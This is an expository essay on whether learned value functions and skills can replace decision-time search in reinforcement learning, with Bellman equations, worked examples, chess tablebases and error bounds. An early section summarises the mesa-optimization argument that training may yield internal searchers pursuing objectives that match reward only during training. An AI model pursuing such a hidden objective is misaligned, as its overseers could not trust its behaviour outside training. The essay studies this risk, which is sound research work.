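# Learned value functions and learned skills as substitutes for search at decision time

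## The case for search on long tasks, and the reply

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns over many attempts to choose actions that earn more reward, a number that scores the result of each action. Many of the tasks researchers study are long. A chess game can run to a hundred moves, and a robot crossing a building makes thousands of small motor adjustments. In both cases, an early mistake can determine the outcome well before any reward arrives.

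A program can deal with this delay by searching through possible futures each time it has to act and picking the action that leads to the best one. Or it can act immediately, using value estimates and skills it learned in training. Engineers care how far learning can replace search because search is slow. The question also matters in AI safety because, according to a much-discussed argument, some tasks will push training towards systems that do their own searching, possibly for goals that nobody chose.

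### Two ways of choosing an action

Sutton and Barto (2018) lay out the standard vocabulary in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The *agent* is the part that learns and decides, and everything else is its environment. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, and the environment returns a *reward* (a single number) and a new state.

One of the chapter's exercises, lightly adapted here, is about the smallest task in which looking ahead helps. A robot at a junction can turn left or right, and either way it returns to the junction on the next step. Turning left earns 1 immediately and nothing on the return step, while turning right earns nothing immediately and 2 on the return step. The robot repeats this choice forever. The task has three states (the junction, the left room and the right room), and the robot has a real choice only at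 the junction.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The robot has two simple policies, always left and always right. Since it never stops, both earn an infinite total reward. The usual way to compare them is to use a *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The discount factor therefore largely determines the *horizon*, the number of steps over which an action's consequences matter. At γ = 0 the robot should turn left, because only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.5 the two policies tie, and above that right is better.

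A *world model* is an exact or learned description of the next state and reward that each action leads to, with probabilities where chance plays a part. With its four-line world model, the robot can perform *decision-time search*, which means using a world model to compare possible sequences of future actions when choosing an action. If γ = 0.9 and the robot looks one step ahead, it compares 1 with 0 and turns left, which is wrong. If it looks two steps ahead, it compares 1 with 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and turns right.

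Searching two steps ahead takes little computation, but a task with two options at each of forty steps has about a trillion possible sequences, and chess offers far more than two options. Practical programs never examine every sequence. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the strongest Go programs of the late 2010s, builds a tree of possible moves and mostly explores the branches that look promising so far.

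The alternative is to store the answer. The *state value* V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s, and the *action value* Q(s,a) is the same total when the agent first takes action a. If the robot acts as well as possible after its first move, turning right at the junction is worth 9.47 and turning left 8.67. A robot that has these two numbers compares them and turns right, without looking further ahead or using a world model. The action with the highest estimated value is called the *greedy action*. A robot that has only state values needs the model for one step, to see which room each turn leads to. Training can estimate these values with the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the value of the next.

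### Why training might produce a searcher

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when a trained model will itself be an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Producing good results is not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the search for a good shape.

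Training is an optimization process that searches through settings of a network's parameters, and Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. When the network it finds is also an optimizer, they call that network a *mesa-optimizer*. They worry about decision-time search that training produces without anyone asking for it, unlike the tree search that programmers write into a chess program. A mesa-optimizer has its own objective, which may match the reward only on the training examples. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door.

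Why would training find a searcher in the first place? Hubinger and colleagues begin from the idea that good performance takes some minimum amount of optimization, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Either training or the trained model can do this work. Training has to spread its effort over every situation the model may meet, whereas a model that searches can spend all its effort on the situation in front of it. They put this into a toy model. Let P be the optimization that training applies, N the number of situations that each need a completely different policy, x the optimization that the model performs for itself in each situation, and f(x) what training must spend to produce a model capable of that. Training then favours the x that maximizes

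(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and training must use 200 of them to produce a model that can get 20 bits from search in each situation. With 5 situations, training alone gives each one 200 bits, while the model that searches gets 160 + 20 = 180. With 100 situations, training alone gives each one 10 bits, while the model that searches gets 8 + 20 = 28. Search does better when the number of situations, N, exceeds f(x)/x, which is 10 here. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

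They also argue from compression. Training tends to favour simple models, and a short search procedure can stand in for a very complicated policy. For example, a program that can find its way through any maze is shorter than a list of every turn through a long one. In a 2021 interview with Filan for the AXRP podcast, Hubinger gave the same two reasons for expecting learned search, that it generalizes well and that it is a relatively simple procedure.

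The paper also lists conditions that make learned search less likely. Simple rules solve tic-tac-toe, so search has no advantage there. A penalty on running time favours heuristics worked out in advance. Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves a network in small steps, so it can miss a search algorithm that helps only once most of it is in place. In the forum version of the argument, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the same researchers suggest that building tree search into a system by hand may lower the benefit of learning it. They grant that for many models of the time, which used vastly more computation in training than in running, it seemed better to leave most of the work to training, with chess, Go and shogi as exceptions. They wrote that if a plain deep Q-network (a network that outputs action values) could be trained to play chess well under reasonable limits on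 computation, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

Long horizons matter indirectly, through their effects on the listed conditions. Each additional move multiplies the possible positions, so a long game in a branching environment keeps producing positions that training never covered, which amounts to a large N. A long route also takes more space to memorize, which strengthens the compression argument. And a network that can carry information from one step to the next can spread a computation over many steps, which gives it more time to search.

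These are reasons to expect search on tasks that are both long and varied. The common claim that long tasks push systems towards internal search leaves out variety, and examples of long tasks chosen by intuition tend to hide the difference between length and variety. The robot at the junction, for example, faces an infinite task that the rule "turn right" solves.

### The reply

The parts of the reply are scattered across a textbook, some forum essays and the practice of people who build agents, and no single author seems to have combined them all. Together they make a stronger case than any of them does alone.

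For value functions, the reply rests on a theorem. If an agent has the exact optimal state values, the action that looks best after one step of lookahead is optimal over the whole future. Sutton and Barto explain that the optimal value function "already takes into account the reward consequences of all possible future behavior". With exact action values, the agent doesn't need even that one step. Considering a consequence a thousand steps away therefore takes no more computation at decision time than considering one two steps away.

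The value estimates don't need to be exact either, because the greedy action is correct whenever the best action has the highest estimate. The robot's two action values differ by 0.8 (the *action gap*), so it still turns right if each estimate is off by less than 0.4.

Skills reduce the number of decisions. A *skill* is a learned behaviour that runs for many steps, with a rule for where it may start and when it stops. The theory doesn't require actions to be low-level motor commands. Sutton and Barto's examples of actions range from setting the voltage on a robot's joint to deciding whether to go to graduate school. In their golf example, an action is a whole stroke, so a good player finishes the hole in three decisions. In the earlier task with two options at each of forty steps, an agent with two skills that each last ten steps faces four decisions and sixteen possible sequences instead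 of about a trillion. Any remaining planning takes little compute, and the learned values that could replace it have to span only four decisions.

The third strand is about computation. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues against the compression argument. Short programs tend to be searches when running time is unlimited, but a neural network has a fixed budget, which in the essay's example is at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Whatever the network uses to evaluate candidates, it can't use to run a better policy. On this view, training favors the best use of that budget, which may well be a diffuse bundle of heuristics. The essay makes an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, where no shortcut exists and search takes little extra computation. One reader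 objected that a network could learn many heuristics and also a more efficient search that uses them. The essay's author agreed that search comes in degrees, which leaves open a large middle ground that neither side's simple picture describes.

Only a short forum comment, *long term planning is hard but maybe not super hard*, applies the idea to the length of the task. It argues that when training gives feedback over short spans, a solution simpler than long-term planning usually satisfies that feedback, so gradient descent does not typically produce planning. This is an opinion with no experiment behind it, but it identifies a real gap in the case for search, because a long task does not reward long-range planning unless the training signal is long-range too.

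The reply also applies to the toy model, whose term P/N assumes that every situation needs its own policy and that nothing learned about one carries over to another. A value network is useful only because that assumption is false. If training on one chess position improves the network's judgement of a million others, the training effort is not divided N ways, and the crossover at which search wins moves further out, by an amount that experiments would have to determine.

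Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, brought the term *amortised optimization* into this debate. It means optimizing during training so that a learned function can later return an answer without optimizing anew. There is disagreement about whether amortised systems are safer than ones that search directly.

### What the evidence has to settle

The theorem about greedy action assumes exact values, which nobody has for an interesting task. Computing them requires a correct world model, enough computing power, and states that contain everything relevant about the past. Backgammon meets the first and last conditions, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving it exactly would take the fastest computers of their day thousands of years. Learned values are therefore approximations, and the reply depends on how accurate they can be. The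 length of the task may hurt after all if small errors at each step add up to large ones, since a greedy agent has no lookahead to catch them.

Learned values may be less reliable when the situation or the goal is new. Sutton and Barto note that TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, played exceptionally well but might choose badly on a large fraction of all possible boards, because games between experts never reach them. A new goal is a bigger problem, since a stored value is specific to one reward. If the payment on the robot's right-hand loop falls from 2 to 0.5, a robot that searches with a corrected world model turns left at the next opportunity, while one that relies on its stored values of 9.47 and 8.67 keeps turning right until more training changes them. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to do better in such cases because it can adapt to them immediately.

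A learned value, such as 9.47 for turning right, comes from earlier optimization. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* describes a chess grandmaster with one second per move, who probably does no elaborate search in that time but relies on instincts shaped by years of play, much of it involving explicit search. By the 2019 definition, a player relying on these instincts is not searching, even though search helped form them. But a network that answers in a single pass may also run a small search within that pass, which its moves alone would not reveal. Similarly, Hubinger told Filan that two models can behave identically in training, one pursuing an internal objective and the other using heuristics, and differ only when conditions change.

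## How Bellman backups turn later consequences into a present value

The robot at the junction could turn right without looking ahead because somebody had already computed the numbers 9.47 and 8.67. The theory behind such numbers comes from the mathematician Richard Bellman, who wanted a mathematics of what *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954) calls multi-stage decision processes. *Chess AI* quotes the principle he built it on, which is that whatever the first decision is, the remaining decisions must be the best ones available from the state it leads to. So an agent can judge a first decision by adding its immediate reward to the value of the best decisions that can follow.

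### The Bellman optimality equation

Write V\*(s) for the state value of s when the agent acts as well as possible. Then

V\*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V\*(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, a is an action available in it, and R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward. A possible next state is written s′, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads there, and Σ sums over all possible next states. The discount factor γ shrinks the later value once because it is one step away, and maxₐ takes the largest value of the bracket over all available actions. A state in which the task has ended has value 0.

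The bracket is the action value Q\*(s,a), which has an equation of its own:

Q\*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q\*(s′,a′)

The lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes* point out that the Bellman optimality equations for V and Q differ in where the max appears. The max is on the outside in the equation for V because the agent has not yet chosen an action at s. In the equation for Q, the agent has already chosen a, so the max is inside and applies to the next action, a′, at s′.

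V\* appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation doesn't directly give its value. A *Bellman backup* computes the right-hand side using the current estimates for the next states, then replaces the estimate for s with the result. *Value iteration* does this for every state repeatedly until the estimates stop changing.

### Three states by hand

Suppose a task has three states, A, B and C, and γ = 0.9. At A the agent can go left, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, or right, which gives no reward and leads to B. The only move from B leads to C and gives no reward. The only move from C gives a reward of 2 and ends the task. All value estimates start at 0, and each sweep uses the estimates from the previous sweep.

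| After sweep | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | Estimated value of right at A | Greedy action at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | left |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | left |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.62 | right |
| 3 | 1.62 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.62 | right |

In sweep 1, V(C) becomes 2, and V(A) becomes 1, the reward for going left, because V(B) is still 0. In sweep 2, V(B) becomes 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The greedy choice at A then changes from left to right, since right is now worth 0 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 and left is worth 1. V(A) rises to 1.62 in sweep 3, and a fourth sweep changes nothing. The greedy choice at A was correct one sweep before V(A) was, which illustrates why approximate values can be good enough.

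The textbook page *Decision Processes* interprets each estimate after k sweeps as the best total the agent can collect with k steps to go, so one more sweep is equivalent to searching one step deeper from every state at once. If the trillion sequences in the task with two options at each of forty steps pass through only 100 different states, forty sweeps evaluate just 40 × 100 × 2 = 8,000 actions. Value iteration computes each state's future once per sweep and stores it, while a tree that treats every sequence separately recomputes it each time a new path reaches that state.

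The final values don't depend on the starting estimates. If all three begin at 10, the first sweep gives V(A) = 9, V(B) = 9 and V(C) = 2, and after the third the values are again 1.62, 1.8 and 2. *RL value iteration*, a textbook extract, states the general result for arbitrary starting values. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* attribute this to the discount factor, because every sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less. At γ = 0.9, 22 sweeps cut the worst error to a tenth, and at 0.99 this takes about 230. A longer horizon therefore takes more computation, but all of it happens before the agent has to act.

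### Why the greedy action is right at any horizon

The theorem behind the reply to search, that acting greedily on exact values is optimal, follows from the Bellman equation in a few lines. The greedy action is the one that attains the max, so for an agent that always takes it the equation holds with the max removed: V\*(s) equals the expected reward now plus γ times V\* of wherever the agent lands. The same is true at the next state, and the one after. Substituting n times gives

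V\*(s) = expected value of [ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV\*(sₙ) ]

where r₁ to rₙ are the rewards the greedy agent actually collects and sₙ is the state it has reached after n steps. As n grows, γⁿ shrinks to nothing and takes the last term with it. What remains is the greedy agent's own total reward, and it equals V\*(s), which is the most that any policy can earn. In the example, 1.62 = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2, which is exactly what the agent gets by going right.

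The proof holds however far away the reward is, but "optimal" means having the highest discounted total. If there were five more rooms between B and C, the 2 would be worth only 0.96 when discounted back to A, so going left would be optimal. A designer who still wanted the agent to fetch the 2 would have to raise γ.

### Learning the values from experience

Value iteration needs the probabilities P and the rewards R, and it has to sweep through every state. *Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, needs no model and updates only the states the agent passes through. After each step the agent knows the state s it left, the reward r it received and the state s′ it reached, and it adjusts its estimate:

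V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The bracketed term is the *TD error*, the difference between the agent's estimate after seeing one more step and its estimate before.

Suppose an agent always goes right at A, with α = 0.5 and all estimates at 0. On the first run, V(A) and V(B) stay at 0 because the states after them still have estimates of 0, while V(C) moves halfway to 2, reaching 1. On the second run, V(B) moves halfway to 0.9 × 1, reaching 0.45, and V(C) rises to 1.5. V(A) first changes on the third run, to about 0.2, because the reward's effect reaches back one more state per run.

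An agent that waited for the final outcome would have moved V(A) halfway to 1.62 on the first run. Learning one estimate from another, which researchers call *bootstrapping*, is useful mainly because outcomes are noisy. Suppose C gives a reward of 4 or 0 with equal probability instead of a steady 2, and the agent has been through B hundreds of times, so V(B) is close to 1.8. Now it enters B from a new room, D. If it waits for the outcome, its target for V(D) on this run will be either 3.24 or 0, both far from the correct value of 1.62. If it bootstraps, its target will be about 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, because V(B) averages over all the earlier runs. Bootstrapping also lets it update immediately, which matters when the task never ends. The drawback is that an error in V(B) carries over to V(D), and a long chain of such updates can build up a large bias.

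Games suit this method because a program can generate its own experience. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual arrangement, in which the program plays against itself, predicts at each move how likely it is to win, and adjusts its weights to make the predictions more reliable.

TD learning in this form measures the policy the agent happens to follow. An agent that always goes left learns that A is worth 1 and learns nothing about B. *Q-learning* aims at the optimal values instead:

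Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The target uses the best action at s′ regardless of what the agent does there, so the agent can try poor actions and still learn the value of good ones. It must explore, because if it goes left first, Q(A,left) rises to 0.5 while Q(A,right) stays at 0, and a purely greedy agent never goes right. The common remedy is to act at random on a small share of steps. When the values are stored in a table, Q-learning converges to Q\* provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists the assumption that this guarantee carries over to neural networks as a pitfall. In a network, updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, including those used as targets.

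Between one step and the whole outcome there is a range of compromises. An *n-step return* uses n real rewards before it falls back on an estimate:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

With n = 3, the agent at A sees the 2 on its first run. The difference grows with the length of the task. In a corridor of 100 rooms with one reward at the end, one-step updates need 100 runs before the first room's estimate moves, and ten-step updates need 10. But a larger n also makes the estimates depend more on the randomness of the actual rewards and on what the agent did along the way, including its exploratory mistakes.

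All of these methods still choose by comparing values, which is awkward for an action such as a voltage that can take any value in a range. *Actor-critic* methods train a policy network, the actor, alongside a value network, the critic, and use the critic's TD error to judge the actor's actions. Suppose the actor goes left half the time at A, and the critic has correctly learned V(B) = 1.8 and V(A) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.62 = 1.31. Going right produces a TD error of 0.9 × 1.8 − 1.31 = +0.31, and going left produces 1 − 1.31 = −0.31. Training makes right more likely and left less likely, V(A) rises towards 1.62, and the error for going right shrinks to zero. After training, the actor can choose actions by itself, without comparing values.

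### Chess endings, where the values are exact

People have computed exact values for a real task, chess with only a few pieces left. The resulting tables, called *endgame tablebases*, show how acting on exact values works on a large scale.

Bellman proposed the method in 1965, in a paper that Haworth (2020), in *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables*, reproduces as a supplement. He let f(p) be 1 if position p, with White to move, is a win for White, −1 if it is a loss and 0 if it is a draw, and wrote

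f(p) = max min f(position after White's move and Black's reply)

where the max runs over White's moves and the min over Black's replies. For chess as a whole he considered the equation useless for computation, because there are far too many positions. So he turned to endings with only kings and pawns. Players can undo a king move, but they can never undo a pawn move or a capture. Positions therefore fall into layers that a game passes through in one direction only, and a program can solve the last layer, then the layer that feeds into it, and so on back. Within a layer only the two kings move, which leaves at most 64 × 64 = 4,096 placements. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, credits Bellman with discovering the approach and remarks that the computer-game community hardly knew the article.

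Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built such tables from the late 1970s on. His key insight, according to Cox (2008), in *Play Chess with God*, was that a few pieces allow a huge number of move sequences but relatively few distinct positions, the same saving that makes value iteration cheaper than a tree. The construction, which programmers call *retrograde analysis*, runs backwards from checkmate. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Retrograde Analysis* sets out Thompson's version, here with White as the winning side:

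1. List every position in which Black is to move and already in checkmate. Black has lost in 0 moves.
2. Take back one White move from each of these, in every way the rules allow. Every position this reaches is a win for White, because one winning move is enough.
3. Take back one Black move from each new win. The results are only candidates for a loss, since Black may have had something better.
4. Play every legal Black move from each candidate. If they all lead to positions on the list of White wins, Black has lost, and if even one does not, the candidate drops out.
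5. Return to step 2 with the new losses, and stop when a round finds none.

A position is won for White if White is to move and at least one move wins, or if Black is to move and every move loses, which correspond to the max and the min in Bellman's equation. Any position the program never marks as won for White is a draw, unless it is illegal or Black is winning. The program visits positions in order of their distance from mate, so it doesn't have to sweep through all of them repeatedly. In the three-state example, it would update C, then B, then A, and finish in one pass. For king and queen against king, there are about 37,000 placements of the pieces after accounting for symmetry, and the work ends after ten rounds because the side with the queen never needs more than ten moves.

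Captures and promotions lead from one table to another, so the tables they lead to must be built first, as with Bellman's layers. Lichess' *Op1* (2026), an announcement from the free chess site, describes this order for eight pieces. Endings without pawns come first because they need only the seven-piece tables, for captures. Endings with one pawn come next because a promotion leads to a pawnless table that is already built, and so on up to six pawns.

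A greedy player using a table of only wins, draws and losses could move from one won position to another and never give mate, because every move that keeps the win has the same value, 1. The proof that greedy play is optimal relied on γⁿ shrinking to nothing, but Bellman's f has no discount, so the leftover term never goes away. Tablebases fix this by also storing a distance, which lets the player choose the faster win, as a discount would. Some tables count moves to mate, and others count moves to a winning capture or promotion. The Syzygy tables, a format by the programmer Ronald de Man, count moves to the next capture, pawn move or mate, because chess lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. A table that ignores this rule can list a position as won when the opponent can claim a draw, because its description of the state leaves out the number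 of moves since the last capture or pawn move.

Reading perfect play off the table takes one lookup per legal move. The program tries each move, looks up the resulting position, and picks the move that leads to the shortest win, or failing that to a draw, or failing that to the slowest loss. The tables hold state values, and the rules of chess supply the one-step model. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts the tables with ordinary chess engines, which play strong moves in any position but usually can guarantee nothing about them. In the longest seven-piece ending that revoof describes in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture. No program could search every variation that deep, but a player with the table finds each move as easily as in a mate in two. The table contains no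 explanation of the moves, however. Cox quotes the chess writer Tim Krabbé, who found that a grandmaster understands the moves of a 262-move win from Thompson's tables no better than a beginner does.

Engines mostly use the tables to shorten a search rather than to replace it. They search forward, and when a line reaches a position in the tables, they take its exact value and stop searching that line. *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes much of the strength of Chinook, the world champion checkers program, to its database of endings with up to eight pieces, and notes that Deep Blue had tables for all five-piece chess endings and some six-piece ones.

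The trouble is size.

| Pieces, kings included | Legal positions | Syzygy tables |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 26 KB |
| 4 | 125 million | 4.3 MB |
| 5 | 26 billion | 980 MB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | about 2,000 TB (estimate) |

Each added piece can stand on about sixty squares and also adds new combinations of material, so the number of positions grew 146-fold from five pieces to six and 112-fold from six to seven, and will grow 90-fold from seven to eight. The compressed seven-piece Syzygy set takes about 0.35 bits per position, and Bojun Guo took five months to generate it, partly on a machine with 384 threads. The older Lomonosov tables, which record the full distance to mate, took six months to generate on a supercomputer at Moscow State University. They fill 140 TB according to *Pentago is a First Player Win* (2014), though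 revoof gives 100 TB.

Lichess wrote in 2026 that full eight-piece tables were not on the horizon. Its partial set covers the positions in which at least one white and one black pawn face each other on the same file. These are only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions and take 63 TiB, but they include about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach. Learned values, such as TD-Gammon's, also save effort by concentrating on positions that come up in play. A table, however, can't generalize from one position to its neighbour, so every position needs its own computation and its own fraction of a bit of storage. A chess game starts with 32 pieces, and until only seven or eight remain, any value a program uses has to be an estimate.

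## When acting greedily on an approximate value is enough

A greedy agent only needs its estimates to rank the actions correctly, so the error it can tolerate depends on how close the actions are in true value and how often it repeats a mistake.

### The half-gap condition

The greedy action in a state is the best one if every estimated action value there is off by less than half the action gap, which is the difference in true value between the best action and the second-best. Even if the best action's estimate is too low and another action's is too high, the two errors add up to less than the gap, so the best action still has the highest estimate. In the three-state example, the gap at A is 1.62 − 1 = 0.62, so the agent chooses the best action at A as long as each estimate is off by less than 0.31.

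Large errors in value estimates don't always cause a mistake. An agent that overrates both of its available actions by 100 still chooses the better one, because an error shared by all actions doesn't change their ranking.

When the gap between two actions' values is small, a small error can reverse the choice, but the wrong choice also loses little reward. With five more rooms between B and C, going right is worth 0.96 and going left is worth 1, so an error of 0.03 in each estimate can reverse the choice, but the wrong choice loses only 0.04. In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand used this trade-off to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their values are still far from correct. In a simulated random walk along a chain of 500 states, with γ = 0.95, the value error after k sweeps of value iteration shrank roughly as 0.95ᵏ, and the reward lost by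 acting greedily roughly as 0.95 to the power 1.85k. At those rates, 40 sweeps cut the value error about eightfold and the lost reward about 44-fold.

In Farahmand's theorem, which covers tasks with two actions, the speed-up depends on how rare small gaps are. If the share of states with a gap below t, weighted by how often an optimal agent visits them, is at most proportional to t, then halving the largest value error cuts the bound on the loss to a quarter. If small gaps are common, the theorem does not guarantee a speed-up.

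### Acting on V and acting on Q

An agent needs a one-step model to act greedily on state values, but not on action values. A robot arm has no equivalent of the rules of chess to supply that model, which is one reason robotics researchers often learn action values (Q).

An exact one-step model reduces what the agent has to estimate. The agent knows from the model that going left at A gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, so it needs to estimate only the value of B. It goes right whenever that estimate is above 1/0.9 = 1.11. The true value is 1.8, so the estimate can be 0.68 too low, or too high by any amount, without changing the choice. An agent acting on Q also has to learn the value of going left.

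Choosing an action with state values takes one network pass per possible next state, while a Q network can score a whole list of actions in one pass. A poor model of the environment also adds its own errors, and a small error in its predicted rewards does about as much harm as an equal error in the values.

### The worst-case loss

Suppose every state value is within e of the truth. The estimated worth of each action is then off by at most γe, so the greedy action can be at most 2γe worse than the best one. If the agent loses that much on every step, the discounted total is 2γe × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which gives

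loss ≤ 2γe / (1 − γ)

If a value function V is within e of the optimal value in every state, acting greedily on V loses at most 2γe/(1 − γ) in expected discounted return, where γ is the discount factor. Singh and Yee proved this in 1994 in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tightening an earlier bound by Dimitri Bertsekas by a factor of γ. If the agent acts on action values that are within e of the truth, the bound is 2e/(1 − γ). If it acts on V and its predicted rewards are off by up to d, the bound grows by 2d/(1 − γ).

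With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the bound on the loss is 1.98. Whether that matters depends on the rewards. If the agent can earn up to 1 on every step, values can reach 100 and a loss of 1.98 is minor. If the only reward is a single 1 for winning at the end, no value exceeds 1 and the bound does not rule out total failure.

A small loss in value can also hide a failure to reach the goal. Singh and Yee warn that heavy discounting may leave almost no difference in value between reaching a goal and never reaching it. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 500 steps away is worth 0.0066. An estimate of zero at that distance is off by less than 0.01, but it gives the agent no reason to move toward the goal.

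Simple tasks can come very close to the bound. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −0.0197 for every step it stays in a room, and a reward of 0 for moving to a corridor or waiting there. The room and the corridor both have a true value of 0, since the best plan is to leave immediately. Let the robot's estimates be 0.01 for the room and −0.01 for the corridor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimated value of staying is −0.0197 + 0.99 × 0.01 = −0.0098, and that of leaving is 0.99 × (−0.01) = −0.0099. The robot stays, faces the same comparison on the next step, and so stays forever, for a total discounted loss of 1.97. The loss is this large because the long horizon lets the robot repeat one small mistake.

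Nobody can measure e directly, because it is the distance from the unknown V\*, but an agent with a model can measure how much one more Bellman backup would change its estimates. If no state's estimate would change by more than c, then e is at most c/(1 − γ). Using this bound to guarantee that e is at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99 requires changes no larger than 0.0001 in every state, which is hard to achieve with a neural network.

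### What the bound predicts for search

Searching h steps ahead and applying the value estimates at the end selects the same action as acting greedily on estimates that have already had h − 1 Bellman backups, as *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains. Those backups shrink the worst error to γʰ⁻¹e or less, and putting that into Singh and Yee's formula gives

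loss ≤ 2γʰe / (1 − γ)

When γ = 0.99, each extra step of search lowers the bound by only 1%, so halving it from 1.98 takes about 69 extra steps. With two options per step, a full tree of that depth contains about 10²¹ action sequences.

Search has helped in practice, even though it hardly seems worthwhile on these numbers. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that agents that look several steps ahead have performed "conspicuously better" than one-step greedy ones. Game programs also gain a lot from searches much shallower than 69 moves.

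The bound has to hold for the worst possible arrangement of errors in any task, but most arrangements are much easier to correct. For example, if the robot that pays to stay in its room searches two steps ahead, its misleading estimates no longer outweigh the two payments for staying, so it leaves immediately. Its loss falls from 1.97 to 0, although the bound falls only from 1.98 to 1.96. In chess, a network might overrate capturing a pawn with the queen because its estimate doesn't account for the opponent's recapture. A search of two half-moves (one move by each side) includes the recapture, so the network evaluates a position in which the queen is already gone.

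Search also does better when it reaches positions whose values are known exactly, such as a checkmate or a tablebase position. In the three-state task, every path from A ends within three steps, so an agent that searches three steps ahead goes right even if its estimates are off by 10. If it relied on discounting alone to shrink that error below 0.31, it would have to search 33 steps ahead.

Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that for a task with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor γ below 1, a long enough lookahead is optimal however bad the value estimates are. A lookahead of h steps shrinks an error of e in the value estimates to γʰe, which eventually drops below half the smallest action gap as h grows.

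All of this assumes that the agent searches with a correct model. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) derives a bound for lookahead with a learned model. The bound includes errors in the values, errors in the model, and the planner's failure to find the best action sequence. Deeper search reduces the influence of bad values but relies more on the model.

### Greedy action as a Newton step

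Bertsekas explains the gains differently, starting from Newton's method for solving equations. The method takes a guess, replaces the curve with its tangent at that point, and solves the resulting linear equation. If the guess is reasonably close, the error after one step is roughly proportional to the square of the previous error.

The value of acting greedily on an estimate is exactly what one Newton step on the Bellman equation gives from that estimate. The right-hand side of the equation is a curved function of the value estimates, because the agent's choice of action changes as the estimates change. Fixing the actions that are greedy for the current estimates replaces the curve with a straight line that touches it at those estimates. Solving the equation with that line gives the true value of following those greedy actions forever.

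Bertsekas demonstrates this on a one-dimensional control task, and a numerical example shows how strong the effect is. A machine is x units from its target. On each step it moves by u and incurs a cost of x² + u², with no discounting. The lowest possible total cost is 1.618x². Suppose the machine estimates the total cost from any position as Kx², where K is a guess, and acts greedily on that estimate.

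| Guess K | Actual cost, one-step greedy | Actual cost, two-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.81x² | 1.650x² |
| 1 | 1.667x² | 1.619x² |
| 2 | 1.625x² | 1.618x² |
| 10 | 1.842x² | 1.622x² |

A guess of 2 is 24% too high, yet the cost of the resulting behaviour is less than half a percent above the minimum. Singh and Yee's formula gives no guarantee here, because it divides by 1 − γ, which is zero without discounting. The guess of 0.1 shows that a single Newton step can go badly wrong from a poor starting point. A second step of lookahead mostly fixes this, because it acts as a round of value iteration that moves the guess closer to the true value before the Newton step. Bertsekas makes the general point that longer lookahead widens the range of starting points from which the Newton step works.

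For a task with finitely many states and actions, the curve is made of straight pieces. Once the estimates are close enough to V\* that every greedy action is correct, the tangent matches the piece containing the exact answer, so one step gives that answer. This argument gives the half-gap condition again.

Bertsekas concludes that the computation done during play matters more than the training before it. His main evidence is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its training produces a network that can choose a move instantly, but the program doesn't play that network's moves directly, and Bertsekas says they are too inaccurate. *On-Line Policy Iteration with Trajectory-Driven Policy Generation* (2026) likewise says that TD-Gammon and AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, get a much better policy by adding a round of improvement during play.

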